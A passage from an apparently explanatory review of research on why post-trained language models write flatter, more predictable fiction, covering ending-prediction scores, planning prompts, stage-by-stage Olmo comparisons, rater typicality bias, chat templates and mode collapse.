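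The scholars agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, whereas the seven students who compared AI stories for psychological depth had reached only 0.07. Tension may be easier to agree on than depth, but Sui and colleagues also chose stories that differed widely, which raises agreement.

Three of the scholars then checked 600 of the predicted endings, with two people judging each. When both judges agreed, Qwen3-8B matched their verdict 68.3 per cent of the time. It did worse in the last third of the stories, where its kappa with the judges was 0.27, compared with 0.50 between the judges themselves. This is a serious weakness because the largest gap between the magazine and the models also lies near the end.

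Differences in the instructions may have contributed to the disagreement. Sui and colleagues describe the standard for a match as strict and told the scholars that a vague thematic similarity wasn't enough. The prompt for Qwen3-8B is more lenient, allowing a match based on similar types of events or a matching emotional arc. The model accepted 88 endings that both readers had rejected and rejected 46 that both had accepted.

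The method may also be circular. Language models share habits, so one model may easily predict another's story even when a human reader wouldn't. The low scores for AI stories would then measure how closely they resemble what Qwen would write. Sui and colleagues reply that they used Qwen only to evaluate the stories in their planning experiments, not to write them, and that the method correctly ranks human collections of known quality.

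Neither answer fully meets the objection. A separate evaluator can still share the habits of the models that wrote the stories, as the clustering of five developers' models in *StoryScope* suggests. The human collections rank in the right order on the mean no-rate, but the uncurated amateur stories do better than the curated ones late in the story. The human ratings don't help either, because AI wrote all six stories. Asking people to guess the endings of both human and AI stories would give better evidence. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites a related experiment, in which annotators found human endings more surprising than AI endings and preferred them.

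### A happy ending can be hard to predict

A romantic comedy can keep its audience guessing who will marry whom until the last scene, while *Romeo and Juliet* announces the lovers' deaths in its prologue. An AI story could therefore have a very low no-rate despite ending in disaster, or a high one despite being cheerful. Tian and colleagues' arcs record whether fortunes rise or fall, so they can't show how soon a reader can predict the outcome.

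Tidiness is also separate from happiness. Of the five models in *StoryScope*, Gemini wrote the tidiest endings and the bleakest settings, and 88 per cent of its stories took place somewhere oppressive. GPT-5.4 more often left reconciliations partial or ambiguous, while Claude kept events at an even level and preferred quiet endings.

John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", one of the magazine stories, ends neither happily nor sadly. A husband walks an attractive guest home through the snow while his wife stays behind with a cold. The guest invites him up to her flat, and he leaves before anything happens. With 91 per cent of the text revealed, 45 per cent of the guesses about the ending were still wrong.

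Sui and colleagues acknowledge that unpredictability isn't the same as quality, since an incoherent story is also hard to predict. A story can also score low without being dull. Joy Williams's "The Fellow", in which a writer vanishes in a flood and a dog begins to speak, has a mean no-rate of 0.403, well below the models' average. Its curve reverses direction unusually often because each revelation briefly makes the ending guessable before another changes it.

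In practice, happy endings may still affect the no-rate, because Qwen3-8B can accept a guess on the grounds that its emotional arc matches the real one. If nearly all of a model's stories end warmly, Qwen3-32B can guess a warm ending every time and often be right without foreseeing any particular event.

The distinction also matters for the safety-training hypothesis. Training a model to avoid distressing material could plausibly make it less likely to write a story in which the hero is ruined. It is less obvious why that training would make the model reveal too soon whether two adults in a bookshop like each other, since nothing in that scene is distressing.

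### Writing with a plan

The bookshop comes from an EQ-Bench prompt that Sui and colleagues examined closely. A famous actor hides from photographers in a small Welsh bookshop and talks to its unimpressed owner, and the story must end on a quiet, ambiguous moment. About two-thirds of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.6's ordinary version, the owner invites the actor into the back room for tea and praises his honesty. Their mutual attraction is now plain, and the no-rate falls to 0.29. The story ends quietly, with neither suggesting that he leave, but little remains in doubt.

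Sui and colleagues then had the same model write from a detailed plan. The model first extracts seven scenes from a well-known human-written story, noting what happens in each and which technique makes it work. Next, it adapts this outline to the new idea. For every scene, it specifies what the reader will learn, what will stay hidden and how the stakes will rise. Finally, it writes the story from the plan, with an instruction to sustain the tension.

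In the planned bookshop story, the two characters part without mentioning any attraction. The owner has made an error in her accounts, and the story ends: "She sat with the mistake for a moment before she fixed it." The no-rate stays above 0.85 until 85 per cent of the way through the story. Planning changed the plot, but the owner still has a stock name, Elara.

Across the 32 EQ-Bench prompts, planning raised the late no-rate significantly for all three models:

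| Model | Mean no-rate, ordinary | Mean no-rate, planned | Late no-rate, ordinary | Late no-rate, planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.606 | 0.749 | 0.137 | 0.340 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.611 | 0.697 | 0.185 | 0.296 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.694 | 0.740 | 0.329 | 0.443 |

Sonnet closed about 90 per cent of its gap with *The New Yorker* on the mean no-rate and 43 per cent on the late no-rate. Its rubric score rose from 82.0 to 85.0 and the other two models' scores fell slightly, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

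When the team skipped the first step and had Sonnet plan from the idea alone, without the human story as a template, its mean no-rate was 0.728 and its late no-rate was 0.398. Neither differed significantly from the full method's result, so the improvement came from making and following a plan rather than from borrowing a professional writer's plot.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 could still write a story that withholds its outcome after all its post-training, including safety training. Planning doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever causes the early resolutions hasn't removed that ability. The tuned model has a strong tendency to resolve stories early, but a sufficiently detailed request can override it. This tendency could come from safety training, from preference training that rewards clear and complete answers, or from the example stories in supervised fine-tuning. Comparing stages of training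 is a better way to tell these causes apart than prompting a finished model. *Narrative Flattening* (Li et al.) makes this comparison to trace the loss of conflict.

The size of the recovery is uncertain. Sui and colleagues used the scholars' verdicts to estimate no-rates for the six stories in their human study. The planned stories had a no-rate of 0.58, against 0.67 for the ordinary ones, which means they were more predictable. With Qwen3-8B, the planned stories had been slightly less predictable. Six stories are too few to overturn the main result. The scholars rated one planned story the most tense and another the least tense.

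Tian and colleagues' experiment provides stronger evidence from readers that planning helps. They compared stories written from an ordinary outline with stories whose outline had to specify a point of no return, a major setback and a climax. Readers who compared three versions ranked the ordinary-outline version least suspenseful 82 per cent of the time, and the version in which the model devised its own turning points least suspenseful only 9 per cent of the time. Replacing the model's setback and climax with human ones brought no clear further gain, partly because the borrowed events didn't always fit the rest of the plot.

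Simpler prompts don't reliably have this effect. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-27B the openings of human stories and had them continue in segments. Another model rated the suspense after each segment from 0 to 100, and the team measured how much these ratings differed from those for the human original. Showing the writing model a similar human story reduced the difference by less than 5 per cent, when it helped at all. Explicit instructions and extra time to reason didn't consistently reduce it either.

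The team had more success when they trained a second model on human stories to predict how suspenseful the next segment should be. The writing model received this prediction as a target and produced six drafts, and the program kept the closest one. Across tests of suspense and humour, this cut the error by 12 to 35 per cent. Training the writing model directly on human stories sometimes matched the human pattern as well, but made the stories up to 30 per cent less coherent.

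These results are compatible with the planning experiment because the studies had different goals. Sui and colleagues wanted an ending that stays uncertain, while Li, Kapadia and colleagues wanted to reproduce the rises and lulls of human stories. In the humour test, the unguided model put a punchline in nearly every segment, whereas a human comedian would use some segments for set-up. GPT-5.5 improved most under guidance and lost little coherence, without any change to its weights. It could delay a payoff when guided, but it seldom timed one well without guidance.

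## At which stage of training does the fiction become flatter?

Most of the flattening that researchers have measured appears during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training (DPO). The last stage, RLVR, adds very little. Studies disagree about whether SFT or DPO causes more flattening, and this seems to depend on the model, its training data and the kind of flatness measured.

### Before-and-after comparisons

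Early studies compared a model before and after tuning, usually on something other than fiction. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2024) studied summaries. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), the 2024 study found that RLHF made a model's answers more alike, both for the same request and across different requests.

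Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. Each version generated 100 fictional customers for a coffee machine. The chat model's customers came from three countries, were aged 28 to 35 and were nearly all women who loved the product. The base model's customers ranged from children to people nearly 70, and some disliked the machine. Both versions also continued the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between continuations was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model.

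The closest these tests came to fiction was a 64-token background for a start-up boss called Steve. Mohammadi attributed the lost variety to RLHF, but the chat model had also gone through SFT, so comparing it with the base model couldn't separate the effects of the two stages.

### One model at four stages

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li and colleagues could separate the stages because the Allen Institute publishes a copy of Olmo after each one. They used four versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model and the Instruct model after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. All four continued the same human-written stories, of which 3,023 came from *The New Yorker*, 230 from the curated amateur collection Tell Me a Story and 100 from the uncurated site StoryStar. A program cut each story off after 40, 60, 80 and 90 per cent of its sentences, and each version wrote five continuations from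 each point. The team compared the continuations with the author's own text.

The measure of theme shows how evenly a story moves between topics. A program turns each sentence into an embedding and measures the distance, or jump, from each sentence to the next. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of these jumps divided by their mean:

*CV* = *σ*/*μ*

Suppose two passages of five sentences each contain the following jumps:

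| Passage | Jumps | Mean | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Uneven | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Both passages cover the same total distance, but the uneven one stays close to its subject and then jumps away from it. In one of the amateur stories, the author cuts from a night in a pub to "Election day is finally here" with no transition. The fully tuned model's text keeps the scene in the pub, where the friends plan a street dance. The CV was 0.25 for the author's text and 0.14 for the model's.

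Li and colleagues used a classifier to give every sentence one of 28 emotion labels. They mainly tracked conflict (anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust), surprise and curiosity, and neutral sentences. To measure style, they used embeddings designed to capture how a sentence is written rather than what it is about. They averaged these embeddings over each continuation and calculated how much the averages varied from story to story, with the human variance set to 1. They also measured how far a model's sentences were from human ones in style, where 0 means no difference.

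These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme, relative to human | – | −8.0% | −15.1% | −22.2% | −22.2% |
| Conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Variance of style | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
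| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

SFT and DPO reduced the unevenness of theme by equal amounts. Conflict fell mostly during SFT, while surprise and curiosity fell mostly during DPO. SFT moved the style away from that of the human authors, and DPO moved it further away. RLVR changed almost nothing, though the variance of style rose slightly.

The final model's average jump was slightly longer than the human one (1.167 against 1.133), so smaller steps don't explain the tuned model's low CV. When the team shuffled the sentences within each continuation, the human CV fell by 0.023 but the final model's fell by only 0.005, so human authors arranged their sentences into an uneven rhythm that the model mostly lacked.

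Li and colleagues also compared the five continuations that each version wrote from the same opening, since one could object that thousands of stories by many authors will always vary more than one model's work. The variance of style among these continuations was 83 per cent of the base model's after SFT and 37 per cent after DPO.

Other emotions did not decline as conflict did. Fear and nervousness appeared in 10.3 per cent of the final model's sentences and 8.0 per cent of the human ones, while sadness and loss appeared in 10.9 per cent and 8.6 per cent. Warmth was slightly below the human level. The tuned model still wrote about distress, but its characters were seldom angry. This suggests that tuning does not make a model avoid everything dark, although it could have taught this one to avoid hostility.

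### The base model is not human-like either

The base model's continuations of *The New Yorker* already differed from human writing, so post-training did not only remove human qualities. They had more than twice the human share of conflict and six times the human variance in style. Li and colleagues suggest this is because web text over-represents emotionally charged genres.

Some of that variance may come from incoherent text. The base model's sentences averaged about 41 words, compared with 16 in the human text. All versions wrote at a high temperature, 1.2, which may degrade a base model's writing more than a tuned one's. The base model's continuations were also much shorter, averaging 12 sentences, which makes each story's average style less reliable. When the team based every average on eight sentences, the base model's variance fell from 6.0 to 2.5 times the human level, still far above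 the tuned versions' range of 0.27 to 0.44.

The excess conflict appeared only with *The New Yorker*. When the base model continued Tell Me a Story, 12.2 per cent of its sentences showed conflict, compared with 11.2 per cent of the authors'. The figures for StoryStar were 9.7 and 9.9 per cent.

A change of prompt also complicates the comparison between the base model and SFT. The base model received only the opening of the story. The tuned versions received the opening in a chat format, along with an instruction to continue it in the same tone, style and voice. To see how much this mattered, the team gave the base model a similar instruction as plain text. On matched sets of stories, the variance of style was as follows:

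| Source | Base, opening only | Base, with instruction | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Tell Me a Story | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| StoryStar | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

For *The New Yorker*, the variance fell from 3.02 to 0.37. The instruction alone, without any training, produced nearly nine-tenths of that fall, and post-training then roughly halved the remaining variance. The instruction made little difference with the amateur stories, and SFT increased the variance for StoryStar. DPO is the only stage that lowered the variance for all three sources, so the evidence on style points to preference training more than to SFT.

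For theme, by contrast, nearly all the loss of unevenness comes from post-training once the prompts are similar, and SFT accounts for about twice as much of it as DPO. With the instruction, the base model's CV for *The New Yorker* rose from 0.093 to 0.100, almost the same as the human 0.101. The CV then fell to 0.086 after SFT and 0.079 after DPO.

### Three kinds of fiction, one style

The final model wrote in much the same way whichever source it continued, even though it was told to keep the author's style. Among the human authors, the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity ranged from 41.0 per cent in *The New Yorker* to 23.2 per cent on StoryStar. In the final model's continuations, it ranged only from 20.7 to 17.3 per cent. The largest difference in style between two sources was 0.61 for the human authors and 0.01 for the model.

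The shared style is close to that of amateur writers. During post-training, the model's distance from the amateur writers in Tell Me a Story fell from 0.088 to 0.018, while its distance from *New Yorker* writers roughly doubled. Researchers who used only the amateur stories would have concluded that post-training made the style more human.

Li and colleagues discuss a more favourable reading of their results, in which post-training acts like a good editor by cutting excess emotion, smoothing erratic movement and making the style consistent. They reply that *The New Yorker* is itself heavily edited, yet the model moved furthest from that source, which is a good answer. They also point out that the model fell past the human level of conflict to well below it. That reply is weaker, because this didn't happen in the other models they tested.

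### Qwen, Llama and Gemma

The team repeated the test with the base and tuned versions of three models from other developers: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B. The human figures for *The New Yorker* differ slightly because each comparison used its own matched set of stories:

| Model | Conflict, surprise and curiosity: human | Base | Tuned | Variance of style: base | Tuned |
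|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 41.0% | 79.2% | 20.7% | 6.03 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 41.0% | 67.6% | 38.9% | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2% | 68.4% | 35.3% | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.1% | 55.1% | 32.8% | 0.47 | 0.09 |

Tuning reduced the emotional share for every model and every source, but only Olmo ended far below the human level. The other three ended very close to it on *The New Yorker* and stayed above it on both amateur collections. For these models, the change in emotion looks more like an editor's correction, the interpretation that Li and colleagues reject.

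The evidence for flattening is more consistent for theme. In all nine combinations of model and source, the tuned version moved between topics more evenly than both its base model and the human authors, though Gemma's coefficient of variation barely changed for two of the sources.

The results for style are mixed. All three base models already varied less in style than the human authors on every source. Tuning reduced the variance further in only five of the nine combinations of model and source, and Llama's variance rose on both amateur collections. The six-fold variance of Olmo's base model and the size of its collapse are therefore unusual.

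These checks compare only the two ends of training. The team followed only Olmo through each stage, so the results can't show at which stage the changes happened in Qwen, Llama or Gemma.

### SFT or preference training?

*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's stories differ from one another. It used 53 prompts from r/WritingPrompts with at least 50 human stories each. Five models wrote 50 stories per prompt, each starting from the first 20 tokens of a different human story. The tuned versions ran once in their usual chat format and once with the same plain prompt as the base models. Even with the plain prompt, their stories were significantly less varied than the base models', so the chat format can't explain the whole loss, though it usually reduced variety further. The paper also followed two generations of Olmo through their training stages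 and found the largest loss at direct preference optimization (DPO).

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reaches a different result for one of the same models. It uses the branching factor, which estimates how many plausible next tokens a model can choose from. In story writing by the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2, SFT reduced this number by 42.3 per cent and DPO by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT reduced it by 14.9 per cent and DPO by 25.6 per cent. The results for the smaller model may conflict because the branching factor measures the choices available at each token rather than how much the stories resemble one another.

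In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) also tested the smaller Olmo 2 on general requests. They gave another model several of Olmo 2's answers and measured how surprising the next one still was. On their larger set of requests, this score fell from 0.481 in the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. About three-quarters of the drop came at SFT.

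Karouzos and colleagues offer an explanation for the disagreement. They compared Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct, two models of 7 billion parameters that go through the same sequence of stages with different data. Averaged over 15 kinds of task, the variety of meaning changed as follows, as a share of the base model's:

| Model | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
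| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Think's examples for SFT came from only two other models, whose answers were probably much alike. Instruct's came from a broader mix, which left more variety for DPO to remove. The two models ended up with nearly the same amount of variety. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct starts as a copy of Think taken after SFT and recovers some variety when it trains on the broader data. Still, it suggests that the choice of examples can determine which stage removes the most variety. Knowing whether the loss occurs at SFT or DPO still doesn't show whether the safety examples caused it.

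The base model's output varied more on stories than on any other task. Its 16 stories from one prompt were equivalent to about 6.9 distinct ones by the Vendi score, which would be 1 if all the stories were identical and 16 if they had nothing in common. After full post-training, the score was about 2.6 for both Think and Instruct. Over the same stages, Think's score for vocabulary variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so a count of different words and phrases would have shown an improvement even as the stories grew more alike.

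Karouzos and colleagues also tested the experimental Olmo models that had reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO. Their stories were nearly as varied as the base model's, but no better according to an LLM judge. None of the rewards concerned creative writing, so this training may not have changed the fiction much.

### Do people prefer the base model's writing?

Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether the tuned continuations felt flatter, and make no claim about quality. The LLM judge that Karouzos and colleagues used, GPT-4.1 mini, chose the fully tuned models' stories over the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. Like the leaderboards' judges, it had no way to detect whether a model repeated itself.

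In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked people to judge poems by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and two tuned versions of it, one by Meta and one made with Tulu 3, an open recipe that combines SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Each model wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones, and the researchers took five poems per model on each topic. In separate comparisons, people chose which of two poems was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred. There were 60 comparisons for each question on each topic, or 720 in total.

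| Model | Originality contests won | Pleasantness contests won | Preference contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Tuned by Meta | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tuned with Tulu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

One of the base model's poems about coffee begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine" and ends by telling the brain to wake up. The Tulu poem calls coffee "a soothing friend".

If the models had been equally original, the base model would have had only about a 1 in 81 chance of winning all four of those contests. However, each poem appeared in just eight comparisons per contest on average. Only a model's best poem counted in each contest, so the base model could have won with one striking poem and four poor ones. A four-line poem also has no room for a plot, so we can infer little about endings or suspense from the result.

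People's preferences correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. The base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. Training a model on choices like these would favour the poem with the soothing friend over the one with the adenosine, though neither poem is unsafe.

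## What besides safety training could flatten fiction?

If raters prefer pleasant, familiar writing, preference training could make fiction more conventional even when they never think about harm. The chat format, which makes stories more alike, and any reward that favours cheerful text could also flatten fiction.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

People tend to like what they have met before and to trust text that is easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters bring this habit to their comparisons of AI answers, and call it typicality bias. They measure how familiar an answer *y* is by the probability *p*(*y*) that a base model gives it, since a base model learns which text is common. The reward for an answer then has two parts:

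*r*(*y*) = *u*(*y*) + *α* log *p*(*y*)

Here *u*(*y*) is the answer's real merit and *α* is the strength of the bias. RLHF looks for a model that earns a high average reward but stays fairly close to the model it started from. A constant *β* sets the penalty for moving away. If training fully succeeds, the new probabilities are

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Putting the first formula into the second turns the bias into a power, because e^((*α*/*β*) log *p*) equals *p*^(*α*/*β*):

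*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*)^*γ* × e^(*u*(*y*)/*β*), with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

Any positive bias makes *γ* larger than one, which favours answers that were already likely.

Suppose a base model ends a certain story with a reconciliation 60 per cent of the time and with a continuing quarrel 40 per cent of the time. If the two endings are equally good, merit cancels out and only the base probabilities, raised to the power *γ*, affect the result. If *γ* is 3, they become 0.6³ = 0.216 and 0.4³ = 0.064, which give 0.77 and 0.23 when divided by their sum. If *γ* is 10, the story ends in reconciliation 98 per cent of the time, even though no rater thought the quarrel harmful or badly written.

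To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of assistant answers that people had marked for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal marks for correctness, the answer with the higher average log-probability per token tended to get the higher mark for helpfulness. The estimate of *α* was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Moving from an unusually unfamiliar answer to an unusually familiar one (two standard deviations) raised its chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

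The more familiar of two equally correct answers may also be clearer or better organised, so part of the estimate could reflect real quality. In four other collections of preferences, raters chose the more probable answer in roughly 54 to 62 per cent of pairs. GPT-4 was the rater in one of these, so the bias isn't confined to humans. None of the collections is mainly fiction.

It is harder to tell how much this bias flattens a model's output, because the formula for *γ* uses the log-probability of a whole answer, whereas the estimate of *α* uses the average per token. For a 500-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to a weight of about 0.001 on the total. An exponent of 3 would then require a *β* of about 0.0006. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) used a *β* of 0.01 for DPO, which would give an exponent of about 1.1. Preference training in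 that study did not reduce the number of meaningfully different answers from a small Llama model, and sometimes increased it. But Meta had already tuned the model, so it may have had little variety left to lose.

The timing also fits the theory poorly. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems at each stage of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model tuned with the Tulu 3 recipe. Out of a maximum of 100 per cent, the base model scored 45.4, the model after SFT 20.8 and the model after DPO 10.8. About 70 per cent of the loss therefore came during SFT, before preference training began. Raters' taste may have contributed to that part indirectly, because the assistants that write examples for SFT have usually had preference training.

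Typicality bias also can't explain where a model's favourites come from. Raising every probability to the same power never changes their order, so it can only strengthen an existing favourite. "Elara" is rare in the fiction in Olmo's web data, and sharpening those frequencies would make the name even rarer. But preference training starts from the model after SFT, which may already favour "Elara" when someone asks for a story.

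The formula has no term for harm, so typicality bias could flatten fiction without safety training. It could also be part of safety training. Raters who choose the less harmful of two answers may also favour the more familiar one, and their preferences would then reinforce the model's habits as other preferences do.

### Asking for several stories with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, which gives their paper its title, is a prompt that asks for five stories, each with its probability, instead of one. The idea is that each kind of request has a different most typical reply. The most typical reply to "tell me a joke" is one stock joke, while the most typical reply to a request for several jokes with probabilities is a varied set that roughly reflects what the base model learned.

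One test asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". With the ordinary prompt, all three published examples continue "Elara vanished" and describe her cold side of the bed. With the new prompt, one story is about an email from an old friend, one is about the last star going out, and one is about a DJ who collapses at his turntables. The method doesn't remove every habit. In another set of its stories, a drone operator reports to a Commander Thorne, who shares a surname with Elias Thorne, a character name many people have noticed in AI fiction.

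Thirty annotators per task rated pairs of texts on the same topic from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One text per request | Several per request | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the method raised human ratings by 25.7 per cent, but that figure matches the result for poems. Ratings for stories rose by about 12 per cent. An automatic measure of meaning showed larger gains, with 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety across the creative tasks. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded stories and poems with EQ-Bench's rubric, the simplest version of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. More elaborate versions improved the larger models' writing.

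For jokes, just asking for several produced nearly the whole gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found something similar for simple questions with many valid answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, asking for all of them covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities, and asking for probabilities as well covered 87.2 per cent. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities. The probabilities seem to matter more for stories, where just asking for several barely changed the annotators' ratings.

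In the Tulu experiment, the new prompt kept the variety of poems at about 30 per cent in every tuned version. After DPO, the model retained 67 per cent of the base model's variety with the new prompt, compared with 24 per cent with the ordinary one. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so post-training had hidden much of the variety without destroying it. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method did not make the models less safe, so a model can evidently write more varied poems and keep its safety training.

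The recovery is weaker evidence that typicality bias caused the loss of variety. The prompt already helped after SFT, before the model had learned from any preference pairs. It seems to restore variety whatever caused the loss, so it would probably also work if safety examples were the cause.

### The chat format

An assistant normally receives each request inside a template, with special markers that show who is speaking and where each turn begins. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested whether the template itself makes stories more alike. They gave five tuned models 512 prompts from each of several story collections, once in the full template and once as a bare request, and had them write ten continuations each time. The measure was the average distance in meaning between continuations of the same prompt:

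| Model | Reddit prompts: template | Reddit prompts: bare | Short everyday stories: template | Short everyday stories: bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tulu 3 8B (SFT only) | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The bare request gave more varied stories in every case. Variety rose by 18 to 37 per cent on the Reddit prompts and more than doubled for Qwen and Mistral on the everyday stories. It also rose for the Tulu model, which had not been through preference training, so the effect doesn't depend on raters' choices.

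Yun and colleagues then altered the template to see which parts reduced variety. Replacing its markers with meaningless ones in the same layout restored only a little variety. Removing the markers and leaving just the words "user" and "assistant" restored somewhat more, but still much less than sending the request without a template. The template also reduced the model's uncertainty about the next token early in the reply, so the reply settled sooner into one line of development.

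These comparisons isolate the effect of the prompt unusually well, because only the prompt changes and the weights stay the same. But the measure counts any difference in meaning as variety, so some of the increase could come from stories that wander off the subject. The bare request also doesn't restore all the lost variety, as Peeperkorn and colleagues' comparison with base models showed.

The template isn't an entirely separate cause, either. Its markers have no special meaning to a model until tuning teaches it to respond to them in a certain way. Yun and colleagues therefore describe the template as a trigger for habits learned during tuning. Some of these habits could come from safety examples, which normally use the same template as the rest of the tuning data. The experiment shows that the template activates the habits, but not which examples they came from.

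### A reward for cheerful text

Preference training can also make every story end up at the same happy event. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, retells an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF. While Christiano was at OpenAI, the team accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. The model then steered every story to a wedding party, however the story began. It usually found a plausible way to do this, but at least once it inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

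The formula for RLHF shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is 1 for a story that ends at a wedding and 0 for any other, and the base model ends 1 per cent of its stories that way. With a *β* of 0.5, training multiplies the relative weight of wedding endings by e², or about 7.4, so 7 per cent of stories end at a wedding. With a *β* of 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and more than 99 per cent do. A low *β*, meaning a weak penalty for moving away from the base model, can thus make a rare ending nearly universal. Typicality bias would instead make rare endings rarer.

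This reward measured cheerfulness and not harm, so cheerful instructions for making a weapon could score higher than a harmless tragedy. Ordinary raters who like uplifting stories could create a milder version of the same reward, and so could safety raters who choose the gentler of two scenes.

The anecdote reached janus second-hand, and OpenAI apparently didn't investigate the behaviour further. The anecdote shows that a badly chosen reward can make a model end its stories the same way, but not that the developers of current assistants use such a reward.

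### An RLHF effect without RLHF

The same essay contains a warning about assigning causes. Most of the essay is about text-davinci-002, a tuned version of GPT-3. When janus asked this model "are bugs real?", it replied in nearly the same way each time that there is no one answer. It gave many of the words a probability above 99 per cent. When janus asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the base model spread its choices fairly evenly.

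The essay's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". janus later learned from several sources that text-davinci-002 had not been through RLHF, and added a correction. By then janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had questioned whether RLHF was the cause. The correction doesn't affect the wedding anecdote, which concerns a different model.

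According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up post from 2023, OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples. The post found that mode collapse was more common in this model than in models trained with RLHF, some of which were less predictable than their base models. The raters' taste could still have narrowed text-davinci-002's answers without any reinforcement learning, because they had chosen the samples it learned to copy.

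The results for numbers also fit poorly with simple sharpening. Raising probabilities to a power would have preserved the base model's ranking of the numbers, but the tuned model's ranking looked unrelated to it. Raising the temperature to 1.4 did little to vary the replies about bugs. At 1.9, the text became nonsense before the model stopped giving its most common answer.

janus had seen a real difference between two models and attributed it to the best-known difference in their training. Anyone who compares a commercial assistant's stories with a base model's and blames safety training is making the same kind of inference. RLHF was at least a reasonable guess, since reinforcement learning is known to make models more predictable. The guess was still wrong about this model, and more examples of its behaviour would not have revealed the mistake. What settled the matter was information about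 how OpenAI had trained it.

### Remedies as evidence

Several methods make stories more varied without changing the safety data, but that doesn't rule out safety training as a cause of flat fiction. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 method by Chung and colleagues that gives unusual answers more weight in preference training. This rewards variety across stories, which most preference data leaves out. In ordinary DPO, a tenth lighthouse story that raters liked affects the model as much as the first. With the new weighting, a well-liked story about a heist would have more influence than another lighthouse story.

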